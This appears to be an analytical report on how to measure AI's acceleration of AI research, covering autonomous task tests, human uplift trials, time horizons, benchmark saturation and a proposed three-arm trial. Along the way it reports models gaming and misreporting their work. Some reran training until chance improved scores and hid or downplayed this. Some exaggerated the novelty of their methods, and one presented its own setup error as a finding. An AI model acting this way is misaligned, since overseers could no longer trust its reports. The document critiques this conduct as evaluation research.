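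GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its method also slowed training, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this. The improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which Owen treats as a failure to improve.

Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left its reruns out of its report. Both models also exaggerated how new their methods were. A company that relied on these reports would have recorded two successes, so the researchers had to check every result themselves.

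The comparison sets a high bar for the models because Epoch AI chose a method that had already worked. Other human researchers with the same computing budget might also have failed to find anything as good. To interpret the 15% figure, Epoch AI would have to give several research groups the same problem and see how many came closer than the models did. The comparison also covers only one method, which is a very small sample of AI research.

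*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) used human judges instead of a score. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the Chinese version of a news report from *Nature*'s publisher, describes the design. The team chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each paper's research question to a system built around Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of computing per question. The questions were how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The original authors then assessed the papers the system wrote.

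They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The system did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck, wrote a plausible literature review and caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when its method failed. It also reviewed its own work leniently, narrowed its conclusions until they meant little, and left much of its time and computing unused.

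Authors who have spent months on a question may judge a different approach to it harshly, though they are also best placed to notice a weak one. Some researchers argue that better software around the model would have prevented part of the failure, and Kirgis and colleagues are still improving their software. Opus 4.8 is also older than Opus 5.5, which did so well in *TasteVal*, so the two studies can't show how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the kind of work.

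Tests of newer models still show a gap. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to check. In METR's November update, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Fable 5 came close to the human record in the NanoGPT contest, but Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. Combining known techniques was enough to do well there but would not have been in InnovationEval. To predict how a model will perform in its research, a company therefore needs both kinds of test and needs to know how much of its work resembles each.

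### The experts needed for human comparison times

Measuring a model's time horizon requires timing people on the same tasks. Two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks take 3,200 hours. At the $150 an hour METR paid in its first uplift trial, that comes to $480,000. But METR uses only successful attempts to set a task's length. If half of the attempts fail after the full 32 hours, getting two successes per task takes 6,400 hours and costs $960,000. Specialists who charge more than $150 an hour could bring the total above a million dollars.

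Even the 3,200 hours are more than half of the 5,920 hours in the smaller trial with two-week tasks described earlier. The work also requires many of the same people, because a trial would probably want to recruit someone who can complete a 32-hour AI research task. The human times are in effect a comparison arm recorded in advance, so if they are meant to show what people can do unaided, these experts have to work without AI, as they would in a trial.

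If human completion times are recorded in advance and ten models take the same test, each model needs only a tenth of the human hours. Times from 2024 also come from people who had not yet spent years delegating their coding to AI, and those times fit thresholds with a 2024 baseline better than anything a company could measure now. However, most tasks from 2024 are too short for current models.

METR has estimated many of the human completion times it has not measured. In January 2026, its set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for only five of them. If METR's estimates for the long tasks were twice the true times, its estimate of the time horizon for a model near the top of the range could be roughly double the correct value. At the current pace, time horizons grow by that much in 3.6 months.

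Short tasks have also taken a lot of labor and money. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that gathering even an incomplete set of human times for two of METR's main task collections took several researcher-years. *TasteVal* pays experts to do its tasks instead of estimating how long they would take, but at its average cost of $9,123 per attempt, three attempts at each of eight tasks would cost about $219,000.

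Evaluators can sometimes compare the model with work that people have already done. Volunteers in the NanoGPT contest cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 recorded steps, The Decoder reports. METR's interviews with contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each improvement both suggested that a 1% gain cost people roughly $2,500. InnovationEval took its human result from a published paper.

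Such records are cheap, but they rarely show how many hours people spent or how many attempts failed. METR says AI's own contributions to optimisation problems are similarly hard to compare with human effort, because people mostly report the successes. A published human result can also quickly become unusable. By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the published method, which tested its memory more than its inventiveness. Epoch AI will need a new human discovery for each generation of models.

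### When most models pass

A test is saturated when models pass so many of its tasks that it can no longer show which of two strong models is better. The table applies the earlier formula, with *b* = 1, to models with horizons of 27 and 54 hours.

| Time a person needs | Success with a 27-hour horizon | Success with a 54-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 98% |
| 8 hours | 77% | 87% |
| 32 hours | 46% | 63% |
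| 128 hours | 17% | 30% |

On one-hour tasks, the two models differ by one success in about fifty attempts, and a single faulty task could hide that difference. In its January revision, METR changed the definitions of 40 tasks and removed 15 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or models could easily cheat. Only the longest tasks clearly separate the two models, and those tasks have the fewest measured human completion times.

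Even after that revision, METR had few tasks left that the latest models could not do. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the upper end of the confidence interval was 60 hours. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A company can argue that a model is below a threshold if the model fails tasks that a model past the threshold would pass. Once the model passes nearly every task, the test is saturated, and the company can't tell how far the model's abilities extend beyond it. This happens when the company most needs reassurance. Opus 4.6 had saturated Anthropic's own tests for automating an entry-level researcher's work, so the company had to rely on the small staff survey that METR later criticised.

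Longer tasks solve the problem only for a while. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year. Collecting two human attempts at each of fifty tasks near the horizon would then take about 32,000 hours, instead of 3,200 now. Horizons also grow while evaluators collect the data. Ten specialists who each work 32 hours a week need ten weeks to complete the original 3,200 hours, during which a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 42 hours. The new 32-hour tasks would still be informative, but models would already pass more than half of them.

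METR has therefore added open-ended tasks, such as designing an evaluation, that no program can score. Models are far from passing all of these, but experts must judge every answer. If a researcher needed two hours to assess one proposed evaluation, fifty proposals would take 100 hours, which is too much work for one person in a ten-day access period. The test would again depend on experts being free in the weeks before a release.

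## Whether tests of the model alone miss what teams gain

Developers routinely publish results from autonomous task tests, but none seems to have published a randomised uplift trial in its own AI research. One explanation is that trials are too difficult, so developers test the model alone instead. Another concern is that these tests miss what teams gain from using the model. Either claim could be true without the other, so they need different evidence.

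### Why developers test the model alone

METR has said most clearly that trouble with a trial changed its methods. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they are redesigning their trial mainly because too many developers refused to work without AI. METR has since run a different kind of trial and tried other methods, rather than simply switching to autonomous tests. For example, Amy Deng tried to put an upper limit on productivity gains using 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with a coding agent, as described in METR's *Notes*, an index of its informal research. METR had also published its time-horizon method in March 2025, months before the trial with the refusals began.

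Chan and colleagues rate tests of the model alone as highly feasible, and comparisons that include people as only moderately feasible. Those comparisons require experts, rules for how they work with the AI, and matching sets of tasks. This is an outside judgement of feasibility, though, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have said publicly that they would prefer trials but find them too hard.

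Developers have other reasons to test the model alone. Of the seven thresholds listed at the start, three describe what a model can do by itself, so a company would need to test the model alone for those even if uplift trials were free. Such tests also make it easy to compare models, which most existing evaluations do, according to Paskov and colleagues. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong results to publish them voluntarily, because the results help with marketing and recruitment.

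OpenAI's High threshold helps to separate these explanations. It concerns how much a model helps researchers, which calls for a trial, yet OpenAI reports benchmark results and no such trial appears to be public. Cost or difficulty explains this better than the threshold's wording does. Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 supports the same conclusion. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that once most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, which is quicker to run than a trial. Anthropic has since added code counts and the pace of benchmark gains, and Google DeepMind also uses company records, so neither company depends on autonomous tests alone.

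The obstacles therefore explain why trials are absent better than why developers use autonomous tests, which they would run anyway. Some trials may also have been run privately. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, three were not going to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

### How a low score can hide a large gain

A test of a model alone can miss a large gain to the team using it, as an Anthropic experiment with a robot dog shows. In August 2025, Anthropic employees who were not robotics experts tried to program the robot to fetch a beach ball (Ilie, Freeman and Troy 2026, *Project Fetch*). The experimenters randomly assigned them to two teams, one with Claude Opus 4.1 and one with only the internet. Both teams completed four of the tasks, which took the team with Claude 181 minutes and the other team 361, a 2x speed-up. But when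 Opus 4.1 tried the work alone, it got stuck on the first step, connecting to the robot, so a test of the model alone would have scored it near zero.

The same thing can happen in AI research if people supply the judgement and the model does the engineering. Against Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6, METR argued that progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only set the direction.

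In a hypothetical example, a project takes a researcher 100 hours by hand, including 20 hours to choose the question and interpret the results. A model can do the other 80 hours of work, but it chooses a workable question only one time in ten, so it completes about 10% of projects alone. If the researcher does the 20 hours of thinking and spends 10 hours supervising the model, the project takes 30 hours and is finished about 3.3 times as fast. If the next model needs only two hours of supervision, the project takes 22 hours and is finished about 4.5 times as fast. That model's score when tested alone is still about 10%, because it is no better at choosing questions.

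One researcher can also direct several agents. If each of five agents has an independent 30% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. The researcher gets that benefit only by recognising a right answer among the wrong ones, because picking one of the five at random still gives a 30% chance.

Autonomous tests also use a fixed list of tasks, so they miss changes in what people choose to work on. Some developers in METR's second trial said they now attempted different kinds of work to make use of what AI agents do well. The time-horizon tasks also leave out much of real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences from real work, which includes automatic scoring and the absence of other agents.

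### How a high score can promise too much

People may reject work that passes a test. METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that had passed the automatic checks of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The agents had no chance to respond to human feedback, which might have made some of the rejected changes acceptable.

Someone also has to find out which results are bad. If a task takes *T* hours by hand, checking the model's attempt takes *c* hours, and the model succeeds with probability *p*, then a person who redoes every failure by hand gets

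speed-up = *T* / (*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*).

For a ten-hour task with two hours of checking, a model that succeeds 80% of the time gives a speed-up of 2.5x. If half of those successes turn out to be unacceptable, the true success rate is 40% and the speed-up is 1.25x. If checking also takes four hours instead of two, the gain disappears.

The formula assumes that a failed attempt is worthless, which is often too pessimistic. If the researcher can repair each failure in three hours instead of starting again, the speed-up is 2.6x at a 40% success rate and two hours of checking. Repair time can therefore matter as much as the success rate, and a test of the model alone doesn't measure repair time.

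When Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, they produced both useful output and serious mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work, but their output on every task would have needed revision or been rejected. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too small an output limit for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A researcher would have had to examine the experiment's set-up to notice the error.

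Even if all the test results are good, steps that AI doesn't speed up can limit the team's gain. But Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Where the known cases fall

The table sorts the main cases by how well the model did alone and how much people gained from working with it.

| | Small gain for people | Large gain for people |
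|---|---|---|
| Low score alone | METR's trial of early-2025 tools | Project Fetch in 2025; Anthropic's research in October 2026 |
| High score alone | Active Site's biology trial; Hua's study of Claude Fable 5 | Reproducing published papers with an agent |

Project Fetch and the paper-reproduction trial each tested both the model alone and people working with it, on much the same work. Project Fetch's result is striking but weak evidence, because there was only one team in each condition and one may simply have had better programmers. It also concerned robotics rather than AI research. In the paper-reproduction trial, the agent needed little help and roughly halved the time taken. That result is fairly reliable for that kind of task, though only five people took part.

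Anthropic matters most because it is the only frontier developer in the table. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, when Anthropic's models were still far from replacing its researchers. Both findings are open to dispute, because METR's estimate was very uncertain and the models' low score is for replacing a whole research staff. The same models do very well on narrower tasks, such as making code run faster.

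Two other placements are less certain. Active Site's trial is good evidence that beginners did not gain much, but the models' high scores came from computer-based biology tests, and no model did the laboratory work by itself. Hua found no clear benefit from a higher-scoring model, but the measure had almost no room to rise. The evidence on the early-2025 tools is stronger. Developers in METR's trial worked more slowly with AI, and for *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025) METR had an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from the trial's projects without human help. The agent passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the work that METR reviewed was ready to merge.

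It is therefore plausible, though not firmly established, that a model can score poorly alone and still speed up AI research a great deal. A company has more reason to worry about underestimating the speedup than about overestimating it, because an underestimate would leave a dangerous acceleration unnoticed.

### When people and AI do worse together

Adding a person to an AI doesn't always help. In a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

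People can show uplift from AI even when they do worse with it than the AI does alone, because an uplift trial compares people who have AI with people who don't. In the same meta-analysis, people with AI generally did better than people alone. If a person scores 60 on a task, the AI scores 90 and the two together score 80, the uplift is 20 points, although the pair scored 10 points below the AI alone.

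Within that average, combining people with AI improved the result where people alone were better than the AI alone, but worsened it where the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good answers. Combinations did worst on decisions, such as whether to accept a diagnosis, and better on tasks that involved creating something. Only about a tenth of the results concerned such tasks, and all of the experiments predate agents that can work for hours, so the figures are weak evidence about research in 2026.

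Later results are roughly consistent with the pattern. When Ilie and colleagues repeated the robot tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, it completed the four shared tasks in under ten minutes, about 19 times as fast as the team with Opus 4.1. A person had little to do on those tasks except plug in the laptop and approve commands. But Opus 4.7 still couldn't program the robot to bring the ball back, which a researcher with more robotics experience managed to do. The experiment didn't include people working with Opus 4.7, so it can't show whether they would have slowed it down.

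If the pattern holds for AI research, people should add most where models are still weaker, such as designing evaluations and judging arguments. Newsroom America gives a reason this difference may last. Developers have made models better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts during training. This method is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

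### Scoring the pair directly

Evaluators can score a person and a model together instead of inferring a team's gain from the model's score. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* calls such a pair a "cyborg" and calls the difference between its performance and the AI's alone the "cyborg gap". When the gap reaches zero in a field, people no longer add anything to the AI's performance there. The post also proposes comparing pairs that include a skilled person with pairs that include an unskilled one, and measuring how much an extra hour of human work contributes.

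A test of the model alone is equivalent to an uplift trial with zero human hours. Suppose a model scores 50 points alone, 65 with one hour of human help, 72 with four hours and 74 with eight. The first hour adds 15 points, while the last four add only two. A company with those results would learn that its researchers should spend an hour on each project and then move on to the next. It could not learn this from the zero-hour score or the eight-hour score alone.

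METR's fixed-task pilot already measures people and models working together, by comparing people who use one model with people who use another. The post warns that such comparisons can make the newer model look better than it is. Developers train models on the work engineers currently do, especially work that is valuable and easy to check, and evaluators are likely to choose the same kind of work for their tasks.

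### When the two measures converge

A team's gain from using a model can be very large before the model can do a whole project alone. Once it can, a person adds nothing and the company needs only the model's own score, so defenders of autonomous tests can reply that the difference is temporary. The table follows an invented project that takes 100 hours without AI, as the model takes over more of it.

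| Human hours still needed | Speed-up in human time | Projects the model completes alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1x | None |
| 50 | 2x | None |
| 11 | 9x | None |
| 0 | No limit | All |

Researchers get nine times as much done before the model completes a single project. Under the square-root rule described earlier, nine times the labour makes algorithms improve three times as fast. Growth in computing power, which supplies the other half of baseline progress, stays the same, so the overall pace of AI progress doubles. A real test would give some warning, because it would include shorter tasks that the model could finish. But a company that waited for the model to complete whole projects would notice the acceleration too late.

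The measures converge only if the model also chooses and checks the work, and its results are good enough to use without review. This has happened for some tasks, such as basic chart-making, which Hong and colleagues removed from Epoch AI's tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 working alone matched or beat the human result on 15.8% of freelance projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. For the remaining 84%, the score doesn't show whether the model's attempt would have saved a person any time.

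Convergence can also be fast. Ilie and colleagues describe a sequence in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally models do the work alone. Most of the robot tasks went from the first stage to the last in less than a year. A trial that takes a year to organise could therefore measure a way of working that has already disappeared. This is a good reason to run autonomous tests as well.

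### A trial with three arms

Chan and colleagues propose giving the same AI research tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. Researchers can answer a different question by comparing each pair of conditions.

| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| People with AI and people alone | Uplift |
| People with AI and AI alone | What people still add |
| AI alone and people alone | How close the AI is to replacing people on these tasks |

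Suppose a task takes people 20 hours, AI alone 25 hours, and the two together 8 hours. The uplift is 2.5x, even though a test of the model alone would show it to be slower than people. If AI alone also took 8 hours, the uplift would still be 2.5x, but the people would be adding nothing. An uplift trial that only compares people with and without AI can't distinguish these situations. They call for different safeguards, because in the second the company could run as many AI researchers as it had chips for.

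Experimenters have to decide in advance what people in the joint arm may do. Chan and colleagues point out that if people mainly review the AI's work and the joint arm does best, human oversight is improving the results. If people and AI divide the tasks and work in parallel, the same result isn't evidence about oversight. The joint arm also has more resources. Eight hours of an expert's time costs $1,200 at the $150 an hour METR once paid, so a fair comparison would give the AI working alone another $1,200 of computing.

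Adding the AI-only arm takes little extra work if the company already has results from people. The arm with people alone is still the hard one to fill, for the reasons that spoiled METR's second trial. A company could leave it out and still learn whether people add anything to what the model does alone. If completion times varied as much as in METR's first trial, and the model ran alone enough times to make luck in that arm negligible, about 19 people would be enough to detect a 1.5x difference between people using the model and the model alone. Comparing two groups of people would take 37 in each. But the company would not have measured uplift unless it also tested people working alone or with an older model.

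It could restore that measurement by testing both the new and the previous model, each alone and with people. Nobody would have to work without AI. The design would also test directly whether scores from testing a model alone miss what people gain, though one release would be too few to tell. If, over several releases, the models that improved most alone also helped people most, a company could reasonably rely on the cheaper test of the model alone between trials, but not if the two improvements were unrelated.

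The choice of tasks could decide the result. Chan and colleagues expect collaboration to do better on long, ambiguous problems, and AI alone to do better on well-defined problems that agents can divide up. A trial with only optimisation tasks would therefore tend to show that people are barely needed. A joint arm that pairs one person with one model measures what an individual gains, so measuring team uplift would take whole research groups in that arm.
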